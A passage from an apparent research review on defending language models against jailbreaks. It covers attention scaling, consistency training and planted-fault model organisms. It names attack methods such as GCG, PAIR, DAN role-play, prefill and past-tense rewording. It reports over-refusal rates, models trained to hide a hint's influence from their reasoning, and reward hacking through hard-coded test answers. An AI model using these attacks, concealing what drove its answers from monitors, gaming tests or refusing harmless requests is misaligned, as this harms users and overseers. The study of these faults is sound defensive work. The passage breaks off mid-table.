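Models may not need training on jailbreaks to resist them. *AttentionSwitch* describes a defence that rescales some of a model's attention heads. The defence worked about as well when trained only on plain harmful requests as when trained on a mixture of those requests, human-written jailbreak templates and jailbreak strings found by search. Both versions used only 15 harmful and 15 harmless training examples.

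The table below gives the detailed comparison in percentages, averaged over five openly available models with 7 to 27 billion weights. The first five columns of figures give the share of attacks the models rejected, and the last gives the share of harmless *XSTest* questions they refused.

| Harmful examples in training | Plain requests | Human-written templates | GCG | PAIR | All nine attacks | Over-refusal |
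|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 90.4 | 57.2 | 69.5 | 48.9 | 71.2 | 8.6 |
| 15 plain requests | 99.3 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 93.8 | 96.4 | 10.3 |
| 15 human-written templates | 99.8 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| 15 GCG prompts | 99.1 | 93.7 | 98.1 | 92.3 | 97.2 | 11.4 |
| 5 of each | 99.7 | 88.7 | 97.6 | 92.3 | 96.6 | 10.1 |

Training on fifteen plain requests, with no jailbreak wrapper, cut PAIR's success rate from 51% to 6%. Training on human-written templates lowered it further, to 1.5%, but training on GCG prompts did no better than training on plain requests. Templates also gave the best protection against templates, by more than four percentage points, and GCG prompts gave the best protection against GCG, but by less than one point. Training on a particular attack therefore gives some extra protection against that attack, but the effect is small compared with that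 of practice at refusing.

The mixture did worst against human-written templates, even though a third of its harmful examples were templates. With so few examples, the particular prompts may matter as much as their type.

The undefended models already rejected nine in ten plain harmful requests, so they could evidently recognise most of them, but the wrappers somehow prevented that recognition from producing a refusal. The defence keeps the model's weights fixed, only turns the output of existing attention heads up or down, and trains on the kind of refusals the undefended model already gives. It therefore probably strengthens a response the model had already learned, which would explain why 15 examples are enough. KataGo, by comparison, had to learn what a loop was from scratch.

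This is a fairly general change in refusal, and exploitation didn't contribute to it. But other methods may need more than plain requests. Xhonneux and colleagues' procedure didn't make a model more robust when run without its attacks, perhaps because the procedure changes the model's weights.

The protection was also weaker against attackers who worked directly on the defended models. Against models trained on the 15 plain requests, adaptive versions of GCG and PAIR succeeded on 11% and 18% of requests, respectively. PAIR's success rate was about three times the one in the table, but still well below its 51% against undefended models.

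### What refused look-alikes reveal

A model can reject more attacks by getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or simply by refusing more readily. Suppose it gives each request $x$ a score $s(x)$ for how harmful it appears, and refuses when the score is above some threshold $t$:

$$\text{refuse } x \iff s(x)>t$$

Lowering the threshold $t$ stops more attacks but also makes the model refuse more harmless requests, without teaching it anything about harm. The model follows a better rule only if the scoring function $s$ changes so that disguised harmful requests get higher scores than innocent ones that resemble them.

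Peng and colleagues separated the two effects by adjusting their filter's threshold after training to keep its refusal rate on the training data the same as before. The filter's better performance therefore came mostly from better scores. However, their harmless prompts were ordinary user queries, few of which are likely to resemble jailbreaks. They also point out that the original filter had probably never trained on queries from that source, so some of the improvement could come from the new filter having done so.

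*AttentionSwitch* measured over-refusal with harmless prompts from *XSTest* that resemble harmful ones. Training on 15 plain requests cut attack success from 29% to under 4% and raised average over-refusal from 8.6% to 10.3%. A lower threshold for refusing is unlikely, on its own, to have reduced attack success so much while raising over-refusal so little, so the models probably applied a rule about harm more consistently.

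Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed examples shows why this check is necessary. The fine-tuned models rejected nearly as many attacks, 96.1% on average, but four of the five also refused at least 92% of the *XSTest* questions. Those four scored about the same as random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The training had broken them, so their refusals are weak evidence of what rule they learned.

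The fifth model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, is a better test because it kept most of its general ability. Before fine-tuning, it refused 2.8% of the look-alikes. After fine-tuning on 30 examples, it still gave helpful answers to 96.4% of ordinary instructions, but refused 18.4% of the look-alikes. This is the pattern to expect from a model that has learned surface signs of harm, such as the word "kill". After fine-tuning on 120 examples, it refused 46.4% of the look-alikes and helped with only 70% of ordinary instructions. After attention scaling with the same 120 examples, it refused 6.8% of the look-alikes.

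The questions in *XSTest* have no jailbreak wrappers, so even a perfect score would not rule out refusals based on the wrapper alone. A model that refused everything in Morse code would do well on these questions and reject every Morse code attack, but it would also refuse a Morse code request for a bread recipe. Testing for this requires harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers.

Peng and colleagues asked a language model to write a Skeleton Key attack that would elicit instructions for a bomb. The resulting prompt, which is in their training data, had all the usual features of the attack but asked how to build a device that would warn a community of an emergency. A filter trained on such examples learns to block the style of an attack whatever the user is asking for. That may be acceptable in a filter, since few honest users write in this style. But it fails as a rule about harm in the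 same way as refusing to discuss killing a Python process, because both judge a request by its wording rather than by what it asks for.

### How hardening has affected deployed models

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before and after their release and reports the weaknesses to the companies that make them. It tries to find universal jailbreaks, which are methods an attacker can reuse to get accurate harmful information over many exchanges, not just a single embarrassing reply. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the team that carries out these attacks, uses the time his team needs to find a universal jailbreak as a rough measure of robustness.

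The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The earlier model took about 10 minutes, with a publicly known attack, and the later one took more than seven hours, which the report describes as a 40-fold difference. The institute had by then studied more than 30 systems and found vulnerabilities in every one whose safeguards it tested.

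The improvement was uneven. On a single model, Davies and his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies thinks the difference between subjects explains why a company's safety report can describe a model as very robust while people on social media quickly post harmful output from it, since the report and the posts may concern different subjects.

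A model that had learned a general rule against helping people cause serious harm should be about as hard to jailbreak in one dangerous subject as in another. The gap between five hours and 10 minutes suggests that developers strengthened protection in biology and that little of it spread to other subjects. But the gap may partly reflect that some of those subjects were much less dangerous, which made refusing them a lower priority. A rule about harm could reasonably be stricter for a bioweapon than for an insult.

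These times also measure a whole product, which can include filters as well as a trained model. Davies attributes the gains to companies' targeted investment in both separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges and extra training for robustness, but he doesn't say how much each contributed. One of the two collaborations he describes was on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters of this kind. A filter built to detect questions about dangerous biology would produce the pattern he reports, with strong protection in biology and little elsewhere, even if the chat model behind it had not changed.

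For the same reason, the 10-minute figure may better reflect the chat model's own training, assuming subjects outside biology had weaker filters or none. If so, years of work on refusal had produced very little resistance to an expert attacker.

Davies also reports that, in a competition the institute ran with the company Grey Swan AI, models that scored higher on a test of scientific reasoning resisted attacks only slightly better. Differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2$ = 0.097). This counts against the hope that models will become hard to jailbreak simply by becoming better at understanding what an attacker is doing, and against the idea that recognising harm is enough to make a model refuse consistently. It fits the results on attention scaling, where the undefended models could already recognise most of the harmful requests but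 often complied when a wrapper surrounded them.

More recent evidence is thinner. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 feature in The Indian Express, describes Davies's team getting hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Less protected topics typically took 10 minutes in 2025, so strong safeguards may since have been extended to hacking. Comparing this result with the earlier seven-hour one doesn't measure progress, because the topic and perhaps the company were different. In another test, the team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system until it gave instructions for producing anthrax.

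According to Davies, attackers have developed more sophisticated methods whenever defenders have made progress. A rising time to jailbreak therefore somewhat understates the improvement in defenses. It also doesn't show whether the defenders' fixes covered anything beyond the attacks and subjects they worked on.

### Whether endless patching shows that no rule was learned

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a stronger conclusion from the history of jailbreak repairs. It argues against the view that capable models will acquire human values fairly easily because those values are everywhere in their training data. If that view were true, the post argues, a rule against helping people cause obvious serious harm should be among the easiest to learn. The rule is simple and common in human writing,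 safety training reinforces it, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make models follow it.

Yet new jailbreaks keep appearing as developers patch old ones. Many are simple, such as translating the request into Zulu, putting it in the past tense or embedding it in a data file. A person who understood the rule against helping to make nerve agents would recognise a forbidden request in any of these forms. The author concludes that models learned narrow cues that produce refusals on the training examples, and calls this inner misalignment, in which a model behaves as intended in training but has learned a different objective.

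One commenter replies that many jailbreaks work by deceiving the model. In a well-known example, the user claims that their late grandmother used to recite a recipe for napalm as a lullaby, and asks to hear it again. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe and answering would do no further harm. The model makes a reasonable moral judgement but wrongly believes the story, just as it might believe a user who falsely claims to work for a poisons service.

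That reply works for jailbreaks that tell a story, but not for requests written in Zulu or the past tense, because neither change adds a false claim. The model must also have understood those requests, since it gave useful answers. The same commenter observes that paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak usually makes it much less effective. A paraphrase tells the same story, so it should work about as well as the original if the story alone persuaded the model. The exact wording must therefore matter too, and sensitivity to wording is a failure of answer invariance.

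The commenter also argues that a language model can play many characters, and that some jailbreaks replace the helpful assistant with another one. The "DAN" prompts, short for "Do Anything Now", tell the model to play an AI without restrictions. On this view, such jailbreaks leave the assistant's values intact but make a different character answer. The post's author responds that safety depends on the whole system, and that developers need the assistant to stay in control under attack. This response seems right when the question is consistency. If a system adopts different rules whenever a user asks for a different character, its answers aren't invariant, even if each character is coherent.

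In the most damaging reply to the argument, another commenter points out that every cryptographic system can be defeated by the correct password, and is secure because finding that password takes too much computation. The same reasoning applies to a model that has learned the right rule but misapplies it on, say, one prompt in a million. An attacker who can try many millions of prompts will keep finding mistakes, and the developer will keep patching them. The list of patched jailbreaks could then look much like the list for a model that had learned no rule at all.

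A long history of patches is only weak evidence about what a model has learned. The time it takes to find the next jailbreak is better evidence, especially in a subject or attack family that the patches didn't target. The 2025 figures support the author's conclusion, since that time rose steeply in biology but was still about 10 minutes elsewhere. The simple tricks also support it better than the confidence tricks do, because a model that refuses a harmful request but answers it in the past tense has learned a very narrow rule about harm. To separate the effect of the model from that of its filters, testers would have to attack the model without its filters before and after a round of hardening, on subjects that the hardening left out.

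## Training a model to answer the same with and without the attack text

A model may refuse a harmful request when asked plainly but comply when the same request is wrapped in role-play. Consistency training uses the model's response to the plain prompt as the target and trains the model to treat the wrapped prompt the same way. It directly trains the model to give the same answer with and without the attack text, which other defences may achieve as a side effect. If one kind of consistency leads to others, the effect should therefore be more likely to appear with consistency training than with those defences.

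### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) is a method that Chua and colleagues devised to reduce sycophancy. The developer gives the model a clean prompt $x$ and records its answer $y$, then trains the model to give that same answer to the wrapped prompt $x'$:

$$L_{\text{BCT}}(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x'),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)$$

$\theta_0$ is the model's weights before this training and $\theta$ is the weights that the training adjusts. The loss falls as $y$ becomes a more probable reply to the wrapped prompt. R2D2, the defence trained on machine-searched strings, includes a loss of the same form but uses a fixed refusal as the target. With BCT nobody has to write the target replies. A developer that changes the rules about what the model should refuse can collect new answers from the updated model and train again.

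To apply BCT to jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from *HarmBench* and wrapped them in role-play, added adversarial text before or after them, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and complied with the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on how readily each model refused to begin with.

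### Copying the internal state

Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's activations instead of its answers. Irpan and colleagues first tried a cruder version. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a clean question. Then they ran it on the same question with a hint towards a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones. The model resisted the hint 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the overwriting. When they overwrote the activations in only one layer, it resisted 65% of the time, which suggests that the hint affects the answer through many layers.

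Nobody can do this for real attacks, because the developer would need to know the clean version of every prompt a user sends. ACT instead trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself:

$$L_{\text{ACT}}(\theta)=\underset{\ell,\;t\in\mathcal{T}}{\text{mean}}\;\big\lVert h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x')-h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

The first term, $h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x')$, is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ when the model reads the wrapped prompt. The second term is the original model's activation at the matching token of the clean prompt, and it stays fixed as a target. The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains the closing tokens that the two prompts share.

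If the wrapper comes before the request, the shared closing tokens include the end of the request. If the attacker adds text at the end, the shared tokens may be only the formatting that closes the user's message. These tokens can still matter because each token's activation depends on all the text before it, and the model starts its reply from the last one. Irpan and colleagues restricted the loss to the closing tokens because matching activations at every position made the model's behaviour diverge.

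### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The largest model in the study was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Irpan and colleagues measured attack success on clearly harmful requests from ClearHarm, to which they applied jailbreaks, and on human-annotated jailbreak attempts from WildguardTest. They measured over-refusal with questions from XSTest and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that resemble harmful ones in style. The table gives percentages.

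| Training | ClearHarm success | WildguardTest success | Average success | *XSTest* answered | WildJailbreak answered | Average answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 57.5 | 89.5 | 98.1 | 93.8 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 38.1 | 81.4 | 95.2 | 88.3 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 77.9 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
| ACT and BCT together | – | – | 6.6 | – | – | 75.7 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 3.5 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 83.7 | 63.8 | 73.8 |
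| Answers from an older model | 11.2 | 13.9 | 12.6 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 85.1 |

BCT stopped about nine tenths of the attacks that had succeeded, but the share of harmless prompts the model answered fell from 94% to 76%. ACT stopped only about a third of the attacks but reduced helpfulness much less. Its effect also varied between models. On Gemma 2 27B, it cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5% with no drop in harmless prompts answered, while on the newer Gemma 3 27B the success rate fell only from 76.4% to 56.3%.

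The second-to-last row shows DPO, which trains on the same clean answer as BCT but also pushes the model away from the harmful answer it gave to the wrapped prompt. It gave about the same protection as BCT, but the model answered slightly fewer harmless prompts. The last row shows ordinary training on refusals written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. This stopped fewer attacks than BCT but left the model answering more of the harmless prompts. So a model can gain much of this protection by training on another model's refusals instead of its own answers.

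Training on a model's own answers mattered more for sycophancy. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With BCT, which uses the model's own answers, accuracy fell only to 89.1%.

These tests included both attack families used in training and new ones. The results don't separate the two, so they don't show how much of the protection carried over to the new families. Adaptive attacks would probably succeed more often than the table suggests.

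### Ignoring the wrapper or reacting to it

BCT might teach a model to ignore the attack text and judge the request, or it might teach the model to refuse whenever it sees attack text, much as a model could learn to refuse everything written in Morse code. The filter on the jailbreak data kept only examples whose target answer was a refusal, so BCT's loss doesn't distinguish between the two behaviors.

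WildJailbreak's harmless prompts are written in the style of a jailbreak, so they help show whether a model refuses text because it looks like an attack. After BCT, the share of these prompts that Gemini answered fell by 25 percentage points, about twice the fall on the plainly worded *XSTest* questions. Gemma 3 27B's answer rate fell less, from 97.1% to 89.4% on WildJailbreak, and did not change on *XSTest*. The sets are small, at 86 and 105 prompts, but Gemini's fall on WildJailbreak is well outside the margin of error. Gemini apparently learned, in part, to refuse text that looks like an attack.

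Activation measurements support the same conclusion. Irpan and colleagues tracked the distance between the model's activations on the clean and wrapped prompts while they trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. Under BCT this distance grew even as the answers to the two prompts became more alike, so the model still detected the hint but learned to give the clean answer anyway.

A developer using BCT could discourage this over-refusal by also training on harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, with the model's ordinary helpful answers as targets. A model that refused every wrapped request would then do badly in training. Irpan and colleagues left such data out to compare the methods in isolation, and expect that adding it would reduce over-refusal. The result in the table therefore fairly represents training on refusals alone, but probably understates how well BCT can do.

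A model could also make the opposite error and ignore context that should change its answer. Irpan and colleagues raise this possibility and note that their tests weren't exhaustive.

### Training against one fault and testing on others

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model to give the same answer with and without jailbreak text also makes it less sycophantic. The test used one model, Gemma 3 27B.

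They added two variants of ACT. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches which tokens each attention head draws on. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches activations inside the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. They also trained against new faults, including frustration and prefill attacks. In the frustration case, a user rejects every answer for 20 turns without giving a reason, and Gemma models' replies sound increasingly distressed. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as an enthusiastic agreement to help, and the model continues from there.

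The table below gives their full comparison. Lower is better in every column.

| Trained against (method) | Sycophancy, relative to the untrained model | Jailbreak success on ClearHarm | Frustration on maths puzzles, scored 0 to 10 | Extra compliance caused by prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
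| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The jailbreak row appears to be the best evidence so far that training against jailbreaks can change behaviour unrelated to refusing. The model trained only on jailbreaks, yet its sycophancy fell by more than half and its frustration by about four fifths.

But the same training did not clearly reduce the success of jailbreaks. Attack success went from 0.49 to 0.51, a difference well within chance for a test of 100 prompts. On two other jailbreak tests, the rate went from 0.34 to 0.33 and from 0.29 to 0.37. Irpan and colleagues had used the same method on the same model and cut attack success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%.

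The two studies differ in ways that might explain this. Gautam and colleagues started from 400 harmful requests, of which 164 passed the filter for this model, and trained small add-on adapters for 500 steps. Irpan and colleagues had at least 830 examples, adjusted the attention weights directly and searched for the best learning rate. The large fall in frustration and the result of AttCT, which cut ClearHarm success on the same model from 0.49 to 0.24, are evidence against too little training as the explanation. However, AttCT raised ClearHarm success from 0.06 to 0.27 on a small Qwen model that had refused nearly everything before the training.

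If training fails at its own target but still changes other behaviour, the attacks may not have caused the change, since any fine-tuning can alter a model's tone. Gautam and colleagues found that ordinary instruction training, with no consistency objective, lowered the same frustration score from 4.50 to 3.20. That is much less than the fall to 0.81, so tone alone may not account for the larger drop. But the instruction training was part of their frustration experiments and didn't match the jailbreak training in data or length. A control trained only on refusing the plain requests would have helped separate the effect of the attacks from that of fine-tuning.

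### Problems with the numbers

Two entries in the table also conflict with other parts of the paper. The main text describes the 0.87 in the frustration row as a rise in jailbreak success, a harmful side effect of teaching the model to stay calm. An appendix gives the same pair of numbers, 0.49 and 0.87, as the share of harmful requests the model refused, and describes the change as a large gain in safety. Because the untrained model complied about half the time, 0.49 could be either its compliance rate or its refusal rate. Training for calm therefore made the model either much easier or much harder to jailbreak, and neither claim is reliable until somebody repeats the measurement.

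In the sycophancy column, 0.04 is supposed to be a ratio to the untrained model, but it matches the raw rate of 0.039 that the paper gives elsewhere for this model. The untrained model's raw rate is 0.267, so if 0.04 is a raw rate, the ratio is about 0.15, which is still a large improvement. The 0.42 for jailbreak training is more worrying because if it were also a raw rate, it would be higher than 0.267, and jailbreak training would have made the model more sycophantic. Gautam and colleagues describe it as a fall from 1.00, though, and it probably is one.

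### Whether transfer follows a shared correct response

Gautam and colleagues propose that consistency training against one fault also reduces another when both need the same correction, but makes the other worse when they need opposite corrections. Resisting a jailbreak and resisting a user's wrong suggestion both mean not following a confident but misleading prompt. Staying calm under rejection, however, means continuing to engage, which is the wrong response to a request for a weapon.

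This idea is sensible and more modest than the claim that training makes a model consistent in general. It implies that a habit of response, such as declining or cooperating, spreads to other situations, and that the habit will be right in only some of them.

However, this explanation doesn't fit all the results in the table. If jailbreaks and frustration required opposite habits, jailbreak training should have made frustration worse, but it made it much better. The evidence that frustration training makes jailbreaks worse depends on the disputed 0.87. The explanation also came after the results, which cover one model and three training runs, so it needs a test on pairs of faults chosen in advance.

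Some support comes from a different experiment on the model trained to stay calm. Researchers can lead a model to adopt somebody's identity by giving it a list of harmless biographical facts, such as Hitler's birthplace and diet. Calm training raised the average safety score of the answers from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to cooperate and treated facts placed after the question as an instruction to play the part.

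Just after consistency training, the model still clearly failed at answer invariance, because moving the same facts to a different position changed its answers. The gap between the two placements was about 25 points in one direction before the training and about 15 points in the other direction afterwards.

Training directly against these borrowed identities worked far better. Gautam and colleagues made 200 training pairs from facts about Hitler and tested a Gemma model on 44 people and characters. Before training, when given 32 facts, the model adopted the harmful identities in 93% of trials and the harmless ones in 97%. After BCT, it adopted none of them. Training on facts about Gandhi instead had exactly the same effect.

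KataGo had to learn each shape of loop more or less separately, whereas this model, after training on one identity, learned how to respond to 43 new ones within the same family of attacks. The repair was also about as simple as it could be, since the right response was always to answer as the usual assistant. A user who wanted the model to play Gandhi or Marie Curie would presumably have to ask in some other way.

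### One internal pathway and a different direction

Gautam and colleagues also looked at what each method changes inside a model. They gave 300 multiple-choice questions to Gemma 3 4B and to versions of it trained against sycophancy. For each method $m$, they averaged the change in activations on identical prompts:

$$\Delta^{(m)}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{(m)}(x)-h^{(\text{base})}(x)\big]$$

The result is a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In the middle of the network, the directions for ACT, AttCT and MLPCT had an average similarity of 0.75 to 0.79. The direction for ordinary instruction training had no such similarity to them, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the result. BCT's direction was unrelated to the other three in the middle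 layers and pointed partly the opposite way in a deeper layer, with similarities between −0.22 and −0.45.

All four methods still act through the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. When the researchers added a method's direction to the untrained model and then cancelled the resulting change in the residual stream at a later layer, the effect on the answers disappeared. The change was also concentrated. Copying the activation at a single layer from the ACT model into the untrained one corrected 78% of the questions that the untrained model got wrong and the ACT model got right.

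The three activation methods seem to be versions of one intervention, while BCT produces similar answers through a different mechanism. This agrees with the earlier finding that BCT moves the clean and wrapped activations apart. Two models can therefore pass the same invariance test for different internal reasons, and they may not behave alike on a wrapper that neither has seen. The evidence comes from one small model and covers only sycophancy, so jailbreak training might have different effects.

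The choice of target also determines which attacks a method can counter. In a prefill attack, the hostile text comes after the user's prompt. Later tokens can't affect the activations of earlier ones, so the prompt's activations are the same with and without the attack, and ACT and AttCT have nothing to correct. BCT trains on the reply, which the attack does affect. After training against prefills, BCT reduced their extra effect to zero on both models tested.

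Frustration is a similar case. It builds up over a whole conversation, most of which has no counterpart in the clean prompt. BCT almost eliminated it, but all three activation methods made it somewhat worse on the maths puzzles. Combining the approaches hasn't helped much so far. ACT and BCT together did no better on Gemini than BCT alone, perhaps because BCT's part of the loss outweighed ACT's.

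### Models that hide the influence of a hint

BCT trains a model to copy an entire reply to the clean prompt, a reply that never mentions the wrapper. The training therefore penalises the model for remarking that the user seems to want a particular answer, even if the model then resists giving it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) suspected that models would learn to follow a hint without mentioning it.

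Their alternative, rate matching, only trains how often a chosen behaviour occurs. It samples many replies to each prompt and marks each one $T=1$ if it picks the hinted answer and $T=0$ if it doesn't. Let $p'$ be the share of replies with $T=1$ on the hinted prompt and $p$ the share on the clean prompt. Reinforcement learning then gives each reply to the hinted prompt the reward

$$r=-(p'-p)\,(T-p')$$

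Suppose the model picks the hinted answer 40% of the time with the hint and 5% of the time without it, a difference of 0.35. A reply that follows the hint gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and a reply that doesn't gets −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. Both rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. The reasoning the model writes before its answer doesn't directly affect the reward, so the model can still mention the hint.

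This also accounts for the randomness in a chat model's replies, which can make a single pair match or differ by chance. Invariance is more accurately defined as giving each reply the same probability with and without the attack text than as producing identical text.

Imran and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, to resist one kind of hint, in which the user presents an argument for a wrong answer and claims to have read it somewhere. They then tested the models on five other kinds. In one, the conversation shows the model having already given the wrong answer, and the user asks it to explain its reasoning. In another, a small black square marks the correct option in several worked examples and then a wrong option in the real question.

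Both methods made the models less likely to follow the hint used in training, and BCT had the larger effect. On the other hints, the two methods did equally well with Llama. With GPT OSS, rate matching lowered the average rate of following those hints but BCT did not, mainly because BCT made the model more likely to stand by a wrong answer already placed in the conversation. BCT therefore did better than rate matching on the trained hint but worse on the others in GPT OSS, as the local-patch view would predict.

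Imran and colleagues then took the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer and checked whether the reply mentioned the hint. After BCT, both models mentioned it much less often, even for kinds of hint that weren't in the training. A control version of BCT, which copied answers from one clean prompt to another, had no such effect. BCT had taught the models a general habit of leaving hints out of their explanations. Rate matching mostly avoided this, though GPT OSS did mention the hint used in training less often.

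The definition of a mention was lenient, and some of the changed answers would have changed by chance rather than because of the hint. Even so, the result complicates any test of consistency that relies on reading what a model writes, since a model could look more principled after training because it no longer reports what influenced its answers.

This matters more for models that reason at length before they answer. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) applies both BCT and ACT to such models. Its version of BCT trains the model to reproduce its whole reply to the clean prompt, including the chain of thought. If Imran and colleagues' finding carries over, a model trained this way might learn to leave the attack out of its reasoning even when the attack works, and anyone monitoring that reasoning would lose a useful warning. ACT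 constrains only the activations on the prompt's shared closing tokens. It sets no target for the reasoning text, so whatever the model writes after the prompt can still drift. Nobody has yet reported a test of rate matching on jailbreaks.

### Self-consistency as a general aim

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that all these methods are special cases of something broader. Standard training scores each reply separately, but many faults are visible only when one compares replies. A sycophantic answer may look reasonable until one sees what the same model told a user with the opposite opinion. They propose training on the relation between replies as well, using a function $\phi$ that scores several prompts and answers together:

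$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big],\qquad \phi=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } R(x_1,\dots,x_n)\text{ holds and } S(y_1,\dots,y_n)\text{ fails}\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$R$ is a relation between prompts, and $S$ is the relation their answers should have when $R$ holds. For BCT, $R$ holds if one prompt is a wrapped version of the other, and $S$ holds if the answers are equivalent.

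Invariance is the simplest relation of this kind. Pres and colleagues use the term equivariance for relations in which a change to the prompt should produce a matching change in the answer. For example, a model that learns that Meiji was an emperor of modern Japan should stop agreeing that the Meiji era was part of the country's feudal period. Rule consistency has the same form. If a question about killing a Python process is changed to ask about killing a person, the model should refuse instead of helping. A third group of relations connects a model's behavior with its description of that behavior. One can ask a model whether it would refuse each of two requests, then send it both and compare the results with its answers.

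Preference coherence could also be written in this form. The model would choose between A and B, between B and C, and between C and A in three separate prompts, and $S$ would fail if the answers formed a cycle. Training on this would directly target the cyclic preferences that a money pump exploits. The studies of BCT, ACT and rate matching did not include any training of this kind.

Pres and colleagues also describe a form of adversarial training in which the model generates attacks on itself. The developer states a rule, asks the model for a prompt that would make it break the rule, and tests that prompt on the same model. Successful prompts become training data. The attacker's permitted set is then the attacks the model can find against itself. This set could be much broader than a list of known wrappers, or narrower if the model is poor at predicting its own behavior.

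Someone still has to choose the relations and collect the prompts, which may be as hard as writing the right answers. Pres and colleagues argue that checking whether two answers agree is usually easier than writing the right one. That seems true of sycophancy on factual questions, but it is less clear for jailbreaks, where the hard part is often deciding whether the added text is relevant. It would be relevant, for example, if the user really did work for a poisons service.

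Pres and colleagues accept that a model can satisfy a consistency score in useless ways, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. In the preference example, a model could do so even more simply by always picking the option earliest in the alphabet. It would have no cycles, but its choices would mean nothing. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining consistency with ordinary training for helpfulness. They also acknowledge that a consistency constraint could make a model worse at tasks that require sensitivity to context, and don't argue that models should be perfectly consistent.

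Pres and colleagues' most ambitious suggestion is that consistency training may teach models to respect relations they never trained on, just as training on a limited set of instructions taught language models to follow many other kinds. The experiments so far support this only weakly. Invariance to one set of biographical facts spread to 43 others, but invariance to one kind of hint spread unevenly to five more, and the evidence for transfer from jailbreaks to sycophancy comes from a table with unresolved errors.

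All of those also test the same relation with different wrappers. As with $\mathcal{S}$ in adversarial training, the developer chooses $R$, and the loss guarantees nothing beyond it. The suggestion needs a harder test, in which a model is trained on one relation, such as ignoring a jailbreak wrapper, and then tested on another, such as choosing among A, B and C without cyclic preferences.

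## Models built to misbehave and then trained for robustness or consistency

Consistency training works only if the model answers the clean prompt well. Irpan and colleagues ensured this by filtering their training examples, but a developer can't filter out a fault that nobody has noticed.

Researchers deliberately train a known fault into a model, apply a safety method and then measure the fault again. They call such a model a model organism, a term from biology. In these experiments, consistency training sometimes made the fault more common, and adversarial training sometimes left it in place under conditions that the training never included. Neither outcome is a local patch or a general change.

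### Seven methods and four planted faults

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, by David Demitri Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK AI Security Institute, covers 108 model organisms built from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Each organism had one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking.** The model learned tricks such as hard-coding the answers to known tests or choosing the most lenient grader.
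- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on risky financial advice made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- **Spurious correlation.** The model learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned ambiance.
- **Sycophancy.** The model saw about 20 examples of an assistant confirming a user's correct answer to an arithmetic problem, and went on to confirm wrong answers too.

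Five of the seven methods turn the faulty model's own replies into new training data. Self-confidence generates three replies and keeps the one the model gives the highest average probability per token. Diverse decoding generates three replies by different procedures and uses a separate ranking model to choose one. Multi-view consistency keeps a reply only if the model gives an equivalent answer when it reasons step by step or uses a structured format. In self-refinement, the model revises its draft. In self-rewarding, it scores its reply and trains on the reply with the score attached. The other two methods are ACT and BCT.

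The table shows the average change in the rate of each fault, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements. The last row is a control in which the model trains on its most predictable reply to each prompt, with no scoring or selection.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
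| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
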